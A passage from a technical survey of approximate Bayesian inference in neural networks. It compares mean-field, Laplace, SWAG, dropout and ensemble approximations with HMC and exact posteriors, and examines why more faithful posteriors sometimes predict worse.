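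Comparing the Bayesian and predictively oriented posteriors can also help find a better model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that the two were almost identical when the model was right and clearly different when it was wrong. Lai and colleagues used their version on a survey of 68,643 respondents about voting in the 2000 US election. In a model where income had the same effect on turnout in every state, Alaska and Kentucky showed unusually wide distributions. When the researchers let the effect vary by state, those two states had different slopes.

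## Small models where the approximation can be checked

In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the posterior is a Gaussian with a known formula, so researchers can measure exactly how far an approximation is from it. Small neural networks have no such formula, but a long HMC run gives a usable reference for comparison. On these problems, the more faithful approximation often does not have the better test score, and the models are simple enough that researchers can trace why.

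### Higher scores from worse posteriors

Deshpande and colleagues set up three regression problems in which the model is a straight line with an unknown slope and intercept. They scored every approximation on 10,000 new points.

In one problem, 100 training points scatter around a line of slope 1, with noise that grows with the input. The model wrongly assumes constant noise. MFVI is almost exact, with a Wasserstein distance of about 0.0001 from the posterior. Inflating its variance in steps raised the test log-likelihood, for the same reason that $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ predicted well in the Gaussian example. The exact 95% credible interval for the slope, the range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, is [0.63, 1.07]. The approximation with the highest test log-likelihood gives [−0.29, 1.99]. An analyst could correctly conclude from the exact interval that the outcome depends on the input,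 but not from the wider interval, because it includes zero.

Practitioners don't inflate a posterior by hand, so another of the problems uses SWAG, which produces the same effect without manual inflation. The 500 training points follow the curve $-2x-1+x^2$ plus noise, and the model is again a straight line. Deshpande and colleagues ran SWAG with five final learning rates between 0.001 and 10, where a higher rate widens the fitted Gaussian. The rate of 10 gave the best test log-likelihood and the worst approximation of the posterior. Its interval for the slope is [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact one is [−1.96, −1.79]. A user who tuned the learning rate on held-out likelihood would pick this setting and could not conclude that the slope is negative.

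The exact posterior is also unreliable for the slope in this problem. The straight line that best fits the true process has slope −2, just outside the exact interval. Given the real scatter around that line, an estimate from 500 points has a standard error of about 0.145, so the interval should be about 0.57 wide. The exact interval is 0.17 wide, about 3 times too narrow, while the interval from SWAG, the top-scoring approximation, is 5.2 wide, about 9 times too wide.

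In the remaining problem, the likelihood is correctly specified. Ten points come from the line $-2x-1$ with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and the model has exactly that form. Two approximations wider than the exact posterior scored higher than it did, by more than the sampling error, but further widening lowered the score. With only ten points, the posterior is centred some way from the true weights, and a wider distribution puts more probability near them. The true weights are also unusual under the prior, which gives slope and intercept a correlation of 0.9. Only about 2.5% of draws from that prior lie further out. The exact posterior predictive scores best on average over problems drawn from the prior, but this problem is an atypical draw. Deshpande and colleagues expect the effect to fade with more data when the model is correct.

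### How mean-field predictions can be too wide

MFVI is known for being overconfident, and it is overconfident about the weights. However, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that its predictions can be underconfident on the inputs that matter most for a test score.

Their model is linear regression with the correct prior and likelihood. Each weight has prior variance $1/\alpha$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the $N$ training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$. The posterior covariance $\Sigma$ has the inverse

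$$\Sigma^{-1}=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\alpha I,$$

which statisticians call the precision matrix. The best mean-field Gaussian has the exact posterior mean, and its variance for each weight is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$.

Take two weights with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1. Half of 50 training inputs are $(1,1)$ and half are $(-1,-1)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}51&50\\50&51\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{101}\begin{pmatrix}51&-50\\-50&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

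These data determine the sum of the two weights accurately but carry no information about their difference. Each weight therefore has a large variance under the exact posterior, 51/101 or 0.505, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.98. MFVI gives each weight a variance of 1/51, or 0.0196, and makes them uncorrelated. The variance of the model's output on an input $x$ is $x^\top\Sigma x$ under the exact posterior and $x^\top S x$ under MFVI, where $\Sigma$ is the exact posterior covariance and $S$ is the diagonal matrix of mean-field variances.

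| | Exact posterior | MFVI, T = 1 | MFVI, T = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.505 | 0.0196 | 0.0099 |
| Output variance on (1, 1) | 0.0198 | 0.0392 | 0.0198 |
| Output variance on (1, −1) | 2 | 0.0392 | 0.0198 |
| KL divergence from the exact posterior | 0 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Wasserstein distance from the exact posterior | 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

MFVI understates the variance of each weight by a factor of about 26, yet its output variance on $(1,1)$ is twice the exact value. In the exact posterior, a draw with a high first weight almost always has a low second weight, so the errors cancel when the input $(1,1)$ adds the weights. MFVI's weights are independent, so their errors do not cancel this way. On $(1,-1)$, a direction the training data do not cover, MFVI's output variance is 51 times too small.

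In this model, running MFVI on the posterior at temperature $T$ leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every variance by $T$. At $T=51/101$, about 0.505, the prediction on $(1,1)$ exactly matches the Bayesian one. However, the approximation is further from the exact posterior than at $T=1$ by both distances in the table, and the prediction on $(1,-1)$ is worse. So even when the model is correct, a less faithful approximation of the posterior over weights can give more faithful predictions on inputs like the training data.

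The pattern holds for linear regression generally when every weight has the same prior variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that MFVI's output variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact one. The proof rests on two properties of the mean-field solution: the trace of $\Sigma^{-1}S$, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of weights, and the trace of $S$ is at most the trace of $\Sigma$. Substituting the formula for $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

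$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N x_n^\top(S-\Sigma)\,x_n=\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\mathrm{tr}\,S\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The bracket on the right is the total weight variance that MFVI misses. So the more MFVI understates the variance of the weights, the more it overstates the variance of predictions on the training inputs. In the example, the missing variance is 1.0099 − 0.0392 = 0.9707. Dividing this by 50 gives 0.0194, the difference between 0.0392 and 0.0198.

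With two weights, the expected excess log loss on $(1,1)$ is below 0.0001 nats, because the outcome noise is much larger than MFVI's error in the output variance. The excess loss grows with the number of weights. Suppose the data carry the same amount of information along one direction, but that direction now runs diagonally across 1,024 weights. On an input of length 1 along it, the exact output variance is still 1/101, or 0.0099. MFVI spreads the information evenly over all the weights and gives a variance of 0.911, close to the prior's value of 1, so the expected excess log loss is 0.083 nats. In simulations with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that MFVI's predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the prior. The single MAP setting scored far better than MFVI, although a point estimate is infinitely far from the exact posterior in KL divergence.

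They also fitted regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of small benchmark problems, with 500 fixed basis functions, which keeps the exact posterior computable. On test inputs similar to the training data, MFVI's predictions were closest to the exact ones at a temperature below 1. On shifted inputs, the best match came at a higher temperature, often above 1. Temperatures below 1 can therefore improve predictions even when nothing is wrong with the prior or likelihood, which is another possible explanation for the cold posterior effect in deep networks.

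The evidence for networks is thinner. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on a sine curve, one with 16 units per layer and one with 512. The 512-unit network had clearly wider credible intervals where the data lay, as the theory suggests. They had no exact posterior to compare either network with, so the wider intervals could come from inference error or from the larger model itself.

### One Laplace posterior, two ways of predicting

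Predictions depend on both the approximate posterior over weights and the model that maps those weights to outputs, and the choice of model can matter more than the approximation. In *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) use this to explain why the Laplace approximation predicts badly when weights are drawn from the Gaussian and run through the network.

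The second derivatives of the loss contain two terms. One involves only first derivatives of the network's outputs. The other involves second derivatives of the outputs, multiplied by the errors on the training data. The second term is too expensive to compute, so most implementations drop it, a step known as the generalized Gauss–Newton approximation. Dropping it is exactly right for a model whose output is linear in the weights:

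$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w^*)+J(x)\,(w-w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the trained setting and $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at $w^*$. The resulting Gaussian is the Laplace posterior of this linear model. Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions should come from the linear model too.

They illustrate the failure with a two-parameter network, $f(x)=5\tanh(wx+b)$, which classifies points on a line by whether they lie left or right of a step. An HMC run of 100,000 samples shows that the true posterior contains only positive slopes $w$. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and also covers negative slopes, which swap the two classes. If training ended at $w=1$, $b=0$ and the Gaussian produces a draw with $w=-0.5$, then at $x=2$, well inside the right-hand class, the full network gives $5\tanh(-1)=-3.8$, a probability of 0.02 for the correct class. The linear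 model starts from the trained output of 4.82, uses its derivative of 0.71 with respect to $w$, and gives 3.76, a probability of 0.98. Averaging in a few reversed classifiers moves the full network's predicted probabilities towards 0.5 everywhere, although the trained network was right.

A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, reached 80.9% accuracy on its own. Sampling the Laplace posterior through the full network gave 21.7%, and using the same posterior with the linear model gave 81.4%. The log losses were 0.605, 2.114 and 0.601. The last two methods approximate the true posterior over weights equally well, because they use the same distribution.

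Linearised Laplace can predict worse than ordinary (MAP) training. On images of handwritten digits, one of the eight small classification datasets in the study, the MAP network had a log loss of 0.094, compared with 0.250 for the linearised Laplace prediction and 0.875 for the full-network Laplace prediction. Refitting the Gaussian to the linear model by variational inference lowered the linearised prediction's loss to 0.150, which was still worse than the MAP network's.

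Some earlier Laplace methods avoided the collapse while still using the full network. Immer and colleagues attribute this to "dampening", an adjustment that shrinks the Gaussian. The narrower Gaussian stays close to $w^*$, where the network is nearly linear, which hides the mismatch but makes the posterior less faithful.

### When a better posterior predicted better

Another remedy is to make the Gaussian approximation more accurate. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022) did this in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* and found that predictions improved as the posterior did. They kept all the trained layers fixed except the last, fitted a Laplace approximation to that layer's weights, and then transformed the Gaussian into a more accurate shape with a normalizing flow. The flow is a chain of up to 30 invertible transformations, trained to raise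 the ELBO. They ran HMC on the same last layer as a reference and measured each method's fidelity by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples, here the method's and HMC's.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST: MMD | Log loss | CIFAR-10: MMD | Log loss | CIFAR-100: MMD | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 1.093 | 0.312 | 0.438 | 0.170 | 0.416 | 0.937 |
| MAP, outputs rescaled | 1.093 | 0.269 | 0.438 | 0.155 | 0.416 | 0.916 |
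| Laplace | 0.418 | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.167 | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Laplace, 30-step flow | 0.012 | 0.270 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.020 | 0.904 |
| HMC | 0 | 0.270 | 0 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.885 |

The refined posterior predicted better than the plain Laplace posterior on all three image datasets and nearly matched HMC. The accuracy of the posterior mattered more than the number of samples. On Fashion-MNIST, ten HMC samples gave a log loss of 0.275, compared with 0.311 for 10,000 samples from the Laplace Gaussian.

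Two features of the set-up favour this outcome. With the other layers fixed, the problem is a logistic regression on features that training has already found, so the posterior has a single peak and none of the complications of a full network. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried several priors and kept the one with which HMC scored best on validation data. Accurate inference is therefore known to predict well in their model, so in theory moving closer to the exact posterior predictive should help.

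Even so, the table contains exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace posterior is more than six times closer to HMC than the MAP estimate is, yet its log loss is higher. The method in the second row uses no posterior and only divides the MAP network's outputs by one constant fitted on validation data. It tied with HMC on Fashion-MNIST, did better on CIFAR-10 and did worse on CIFAR-100. This single correction to the network's confidence therefore provided most of the gain from accurate inference over the last layer.

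Kristiadi and colleagues also dispute linearisation as a general remedy. In a toy regression, they computed the Laplace approximation with exact second derivatives and found that the linearised network's predictive uncertainty differed from that of 10,000 draws through the full network. This does not contradict Immer and colleagues, whose argument applies to Gaussians built with the Gauss–Newton approximation to those derivatives.

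### Uncertainty between clusters of data

A Bayesian network's predictions should become less certain in a region without data, including a gap between two clusters. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two popular approximations, mean-field Gaussians and Monte Carlo dropout, cannot do this in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,a)$ for an input signal $a$. Monte Carlo dropout switches hidden units off at random during prediction and averages the results.

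The dropout result has a short proof. When the weights leading into the hidden layer are fixed, each unit's signal $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant $b$, and dropout perturbs the units independently, so the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max\big(0,a_i(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so it is convex. The variance is a sum of these terms, so it is convex too, and between any two inputs it can't exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. Correlations between the output weights would add negative terms and could break this convexity, but the approximation assumes these weights are uncorrelated.

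For mean-field Gaussians the input weights are random too, and the result is weaker. Take two points $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point $r$ on the line that is closer to the origin than both,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters placed this way, it cannot exceed 0.02 at any such point between them, regardless of the prior or how good the optimiser is. The bound applies to every method that uses independent Gaussian weights, including the diagonal Laplace approximation.

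Foong and colleagues compared MFVI and dropout with HMC on a network of 50 hidden units and two clusters of data. They also compared them with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that has an exact posterior for regression. A Bayesian network with suitably scaled priors approaches a Gaussian process as its layers widen. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were much less certain between the clusters than near them. MFVI and dropout were as confident between the clusters as near them, so the missing uncertainty was due to the approximations rather than the model.

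Whether the loss lowers the test score depends on the data. Yao and colleagues compared ten inference methods against HMC, and their regression network had the same design, with one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. In one task the true function was $0.1x^3$, with no training points between −1 and 1. Probabilistic backpropagation, which also fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, matched HMC's mean predictions but had far less uncertainty. Its test log-likelihood was higher, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC. The model was more flexible than this smooth function required, so HMC's wide predictions in the gap lowered its score, while the narrow ones happened to be right.

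Yao and colleagues then designed data that varied as much as the model's prior implied. On these data, HMC's predictions were reasonably calibrated, and the ranking of the methods changed. The table shows six of the methods. Coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside the 95% prediction intervals.

| Method | Test log-likelihood | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
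| SGHMC | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| SGLD | −3.60 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Ensemble | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| MFVI | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The method that beat HMC on the first task came last on the second. Even in the matched case, the score is not a reliable measure of fidelity: SGHMC, the stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum, tied with HMC within the error bars although its intervals were nearly 50% wider. Methods built to capture correlations between weights did not come consistently closer to HMC than simpler ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the true posteriors in their small problems lacked the kinds of correlation those methods can represent, and that the added flexibility makes optimisation harder.

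Underestimating uncertainty does more harm when a system uses the estimates to make decisions. In active learning, a model chooses which data points people should label next, usually those where its predictive variance is highest. Foong and colleagues tested this on 11,934 measurements from naval engines, each with 14 inputs. They started with five labelled points and let each method choose 50 more. The table shows the root mean squared error on test data.

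| Method | One hidden layer, chosen points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, chosen points | Four hidden layers, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| MFVI | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With randomly chosen points, the shallow MFVI network was only slightly worse than the Gaussian process, so a benchmark of that kind would show little wrong with it. When its own variances selected the data, its error was more than six times larger. It ignored whole clusters near the centre of the data and kept choosing points at the edges. A prediction of zero for every input would score about 1.

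In *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a talk on the same work, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2021) caution against generalizing these results to every use of MFVI. They applied it to a linear model with 21 bell-shaped basis functions. It was overconfident about the weights, but its predictions were quite accurate and their uncertainty grew between the data points. Odgers and colleagues saw similarly good predictions with 16 basis functions and badly inflated ones with 1,024. How treating the weights as independent affects predictions depends on the model that turns weights into functions.

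### What depth changes

The theorems on shallow networks do not extend to deeper ones. Foong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with two hidden layers and mean-field Gaussian weights can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions simultaneously. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units. One computes the desired mean and has a fixed output weight. The other computes the square root of the desired variance $h(x)$, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes a variance of $h(x)$.

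Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that depth can replace correlations between weights. They start with linear networks, where the layers multiply into a single matrix. Independent weights can produce correlated entries in that product. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are fixed at 1 and $c$ is random, the three are independent, but the products $ca$ and $cb$ are always equal. They prove that with three or more layers every pair of entries in the product can be correlated, and extend the result locally to networks with piecewise-linear units. They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match any posterior predictive density under mild conditions. This strengthens the theorem of Foong and colleagues, which covers only means and variances.

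Neither theorem implies that variational inference will find such a distribution. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the good solutions may have a very low ELBO. Foong and colleagues tested whether variational inference finds one in networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units each. At 300 points along the line through their two clusters of data, they divided the standard deviation of the matching Gaussian process by that of the approximation. The standard deviations from MFVI and dropout were often ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. Odgers and colleagues derive the same pattern of underconfidence where the data lie and overconfidence elsewhere for linear regression.

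Foong and colleagues then started a network from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, but the uncertainty disappeared as they continued to optimise the ELBO. The distribution they wanted was available, but optimising the ELBO led away from it, so a better optimiser would not solve the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues ran HMC on networks of different depths, each with about 1,000 weights. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples around one peak of the posterior, one with all correlations and one with none. By both Wasserstein distance and KL divergence, ignoring correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks, but this gap shrank rapidly with depth. On the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, a variational method with full correlations beat MFVI in networks with one hidden layer, but the difference vanished in deeper networks. In larger image classifiers,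 SWAG had similar log-likelihoods with and without correlations.

The two groups' findings can both be true because they measure different things. Farquhar and colleagues fitted Gaussians directly to HMC samples, which tests whether the posterior has a nearly uncorrelated peak. Foong and colleagues tested what variational training finds and how it predicts in a gap in the data. The image benchmarks add less because they are informative only if a worse posterior approximation gives a worse score. Foong and colleagues reject that inference, and the regression examples above give good reason to. The case against using MFVI is strong in shallow networks and where decisions depend on uncertainty away from the data, but these experiments settle very little about standard image classification.

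### Networks with an exact predictive distribution

HMC can miss parts of a posterior, so a network whose prediction has an exact formula is a useful check. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, obtain one by changing the prior. The last layer keeps its usual Gaussian prior, but the inner weights can take only a finite list of values $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$. With the inner weights fixed at one of these, the rest of the network is a linear regression with a known answer. The full posterior predictive is then a weighted sum of Gaussians:

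$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\sum_{j=1}^{J}P(\Theta_j\mid\mathcal{D})\;\mathcal{N}\big(y;\,m_j(x),\,v_j(x)\big).$$

Here $m_j(x)$ and $v_j(x)$ are the mean and variance of the regression's prediction, and the weight on each term depends on how well that term's features explain the training data.

Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 candidate parameter settings from a Gaussian for networks with one hidden layer. Depending on the size of the network and the training set, either one candidate dominated or a great many contributed. With ten inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed noticeably. The predictive distribution often had several peaks, which a Gaussian approximation around one solution would miss. The peaks come from candidates that predict differently, so they are not copies of one function with its hidden units reordered.

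The next construction used a prior restricted to inner weights that all fit the training data equally well. As the network, the number of inputs and the training set grew in proportion, the spread of the predictions increased. The exact posterior stays uncertain, instead of collapsing onto one model as in the large-sample limit, because the data cannot distinguish among the many networks that fit. The prior therefore continues to shape the predictions. An approximation that ignores most of those networks would be less faithful and more confident, but it would predict better if training happened to find the ones that generalise.

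That last step is a conjecture, since Fisher and Marzouk measured the spread of predictions and left the effect on test error for later work. The finite prior is also a restriction. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 inner weights, and 200,000 draws cover such a space very sparsely. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous prior might contain a dominant solution that their draws missed, or might fill the gaps between the peaks. Their constructed candidates avoid the first problem, but they are built using the training outcomes, which an ordinary prior cannot use.

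### Where small models stop being informative

The reference posterior quickly becomes unreliable as networks grow. Foong and colleagues ran HMC only on networks with one or two hidden layers because they could not ensure convergence in larger ones. For deeper networks they relied on the infinite-width Gaussian process, which gives only indirect evidence about the exact posterior. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the HMC samples from their deepest networks are less reliable, even with only 1,000 weights.

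The choice of prior also limits how far these results apply to large networks. Giving every weight a variance of 1 is common, but in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units it produces outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before training. Foong and colleagues scaled their priors to avoid this, and they explicitly left out the possibility that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation might together give useful uncertainty. Large Bayesian networks used in practice may be in that situation, and an experiment with a sensible prior would not detect it.

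Small regression problems also have few input variables, so new points often lie between old ones. It is unclear how often that happens with photographs and how much a classifier's score depends on it. Kristiadi and colleagues used photographs, but their exact reference posterior covered only one layer. None of these experiments measures how well the exact posterior over all the weights of a large convolutional network predicts. Measuring that requires a sampler that can run on the whole network.

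## Long sampling runs as a reference for real networks

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on every weight of a 20-layer image classifier, using far more computation than would be practical. On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate than a single trained network, MFVI or a deep ensemble. On corrupted versions of these images, it was six percentage points less accurate than the ensemble. If the chains came close to the exact posterior, the result on corrupted images is a clear case of better inference giving worse predictions in a real network.

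### How the runs worked

The network was a ResNet-20, a small convolutional classifier with about 270,000 weights. Izmailov and colleagues changed the standard training recipe to give it a well-defined posterior that HMC could sample. They replaced batch normalization, which makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in its batch, with a method that normalizes each image separately. They used smooth Swish units instead of ReLU units to raise HMC's acceptance rate. They also left out data augmentation, the random altering of training images, because it has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

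The researchers computed the full gradient at each step by splitting 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images across 512 TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, with 80 images on each.

HMC also needs a trajectory length, the time the simulated particle travels before the algorithm records a sample. If the particle stops early, the new sample resembles the old one. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, the motion repeats after a time $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of that period, the particle's position depends only on the random push at the start, so the new sample is independent of the old. Izmailov and colleagues used this quarter period, $\pi\alpha/2$, because most weights had nearly the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. Their prior variance was 1/5, which gives $\alpha=0.447$ and a trajectory length of 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001,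 each trajectory took 70,248 steps. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but in a short trial, making the step size five times larger lowered the average acceptance probability from 72% to 46%.

The experiment used three chains, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. This required 870 trajectories of 70,248 steps each, or about 61 million passes through the training data. An ordinary training run used 500 passes, and a deep ensemble of 50 networks used 25,000. Each sample took about an hour, so each chain ran for roughly 12 days.

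### Closeness and accuracy on ordinary images

The table compares HMC with seven methods that need less computation, all on the same network. Higher agreement and lower total variation mean predictions closer to HMC's. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images altered by noise, blur, fog and other effects at five intensities. The rows are sorted by total variation on ordinary images.

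| Method | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 | 86.00 | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 | 80.93 | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 | 78.20 | 78.98 | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 | 77.99 | 0.214 |
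| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 | 73.42 | 79.65 | 0.205 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 | 79.29 | 0.220 |
| MFVI | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 | 75.47 | 0.245 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 | 72.01 | 0.334 |

HMC's agreement and total variation scores come from comparing one chain with the average of the other two. These scores are not perfect because the chains are finite and may cover different parts of the posterior. The preconditioned sampler is a version of SGHMC that rescales the steps for each weight.

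On ordinary images, ranking the methods by closeness to HMC gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The one exception is the preconditioned sampler, which is slightly closer to HMC than the deep ensemble but a percentage point less accurate. The ensemble's total variation from HMC is 0.115, higher than SGLD's 0.110 and SGHMC's 0.109, although Izmailov and colleagues write that it is lower. The ensemble is still much closer to HMC than MFVI is, even though MFVI is explicitly a method for approximating the posterior.

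HMC also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on IMDB, where a text network judged whether film reviews were positive. On five small UCI regression datasets, it usually matched or beat the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, however, the deep ensemble and MFVI had the best calibrated probabilities, while HMC tended to be underconfident.

HMC predicts well mostly because it averages the predictions of many samples. Individual samples fit the training data less well than SGD solutions and predict worse. For some test images, certain samples give the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0. Because the samples make different mistakes, the averaged prediction can be good even when many of the individual predictions are bad.

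These results are for networks trained without data augmentation, so all the accuracies are lower than practitioners usually reach on CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues argue that augmentation explains most of the cold posterior effect, the subject of the next section.

### Where the rankings separate

On corrupted images, HMC has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it is only 0.13 points below the single SGD network, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. SGLD is the most accurate method, but it ranks fourth of the seven cheaper methods on total variation and fifth on agreement with HMC. The preconditioned sampler has the second-highest agreement of the seven but the second-lowest accuracy. The deep ensemble is slightly more accurate than the sampler with cyclical steps, although it is further from HMC.

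Being further from HMC does not in itself make a method more accurate, since the single SGD network is the furthest from HMC and almost as inaccurate as HMC. HMC's uncertainty is also useful in some ways. When Izmailov and colleagues used confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from other images, HMC did slightly better than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 images and clearly better on photographs of house numbers. HMC's confidence can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs even though HMC can classify corrupted inputs badly.

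### Why undetermined weights do damage

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when the distribution of inputs changes between training and use. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average for the ResNet-20 classified 44% correctly and the MAP network 69%, although HMC had been more than five percentage points better on ordinary images. They traced this failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined.

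Their simplest example uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. Let $w$ be the weight that connects one of these pixels to a hidden unit, and let $v$ be all the other weights. During training the network always multiplies $w$ by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of $v$, then

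$$p(w,v\mid\mathcal{D})\ \propto\ p(\mathcal{D}\mid v)\,p(v)\,p(w).$$

The posterior of $w$ is therefore exactly its prior, so every HMC sample contains a random value for this weight. In MAP training, only the prior term of the loss, $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, depends on $w$, so weight decay moves the weight to zero. Without weight decay, SGD would leave it at its random starting value.

Neither value matters while the corner pixels stay black. Suppose a change in lighting raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5, and the prior variance of each weight is 0.1. In a network sampled from the posterior, the signal into a hidden unit changes by a random amount with variance $0.1\times100\times0.5^2=2.5$, or a standard deviation of about 1.6. In the MAP network, the signal does not change. If the original signal is −1, a ReLU unit in the MAP network still outputs zero, while the unit's average output over the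 posterior rises to about 0.25. This disturbance occurs in many hidden units at once and passes to later layers.

Averaging over samples does not remove the error because the network is non-linear. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions average to zero, so the mean prediction equals the MAP prediction. In a ReLU unit, a positive contribution raises the output but a negative one cannot lower it below zero, so the average shifts.

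This can also happen with pixels that are not black. If two neighbouring pixels have equal values in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, and the posterior of the difference is again the prior. That random difference then affects the network's output when the two pixels differ in a test image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the result for any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training set, provided that the first layer has an independent Gaussian prior. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, the relevant combinations are those within each small patch of pixels.

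They checked the theory on MNIST by looking at the first-layer weights along the directions in which the images vary least. The HMC samples had the prior's spread in these directions, and the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 least variable directions, the HMC average lost much of its accuracy, but the MAP network's accuracy hardly changed. Noise along the 50 most variable directions reduced both accuracies by about the same amount.

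The theory also explains which corruptions do the most damage. HMC remained competitive on rotated or shifted images, which mostly preserve the relations between neighbouring pixels, but did badly on images with random noise, which breaks those relations. On MNIST images with added fog or brightness, a convolutional network with a heavy-tailed Laplace prior did no better than random guessing under HMC, while an ensemble of ten MAP networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Lowering the posterior temperature to 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference on average.

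Less faithful methods avoid this problem for reasons that have little to do with good inference. Each member of a deep ensemble is approximately a MAP solution, so the weights that the data don't determine are near zero. SWAG and dropout also stay close to ordinary training. MFVI avoids the problem only in some cases. If a pixel is always black, the data don't constrain its weight, so the KL penalty makes the best mean-field distribution for that weight the prior, as in the exact posterior. If two pixels vary together, MFVI understates the spread of the difference between their weights, as in the two-weight regression of the previous section. This error makes MFVI overconfident but also protects its predictions when corrupted inputs make the two pixels vary separately.

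A different prior could give a different outcome. The excess-loss identity from the theory section holds even for unusual test inputs, provided that the true labels come from a network drawn from the prior. In that case, the corner pixels would affect the label, but nobody could know how without training images that show it, so averaging over all the possibilities would be best. Real digits keep their labels when the background gets lighter, so the prior is wrong about images even though the inference is correct for that prior.

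Here, the posterior does not narrow in directions that the data do not cover, and the model class contains a good solution that MAP training finds. Masegosa analysed a different failure, in which the posterior concentrates too strongly on one model.

### A prior that uses the shape of the inputs

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues changed the prior accordingly. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the distribution

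$$p(w^{(1)})=\mathcal{N}(0,\ a\,\Sigma_x+\epsilon I),$$

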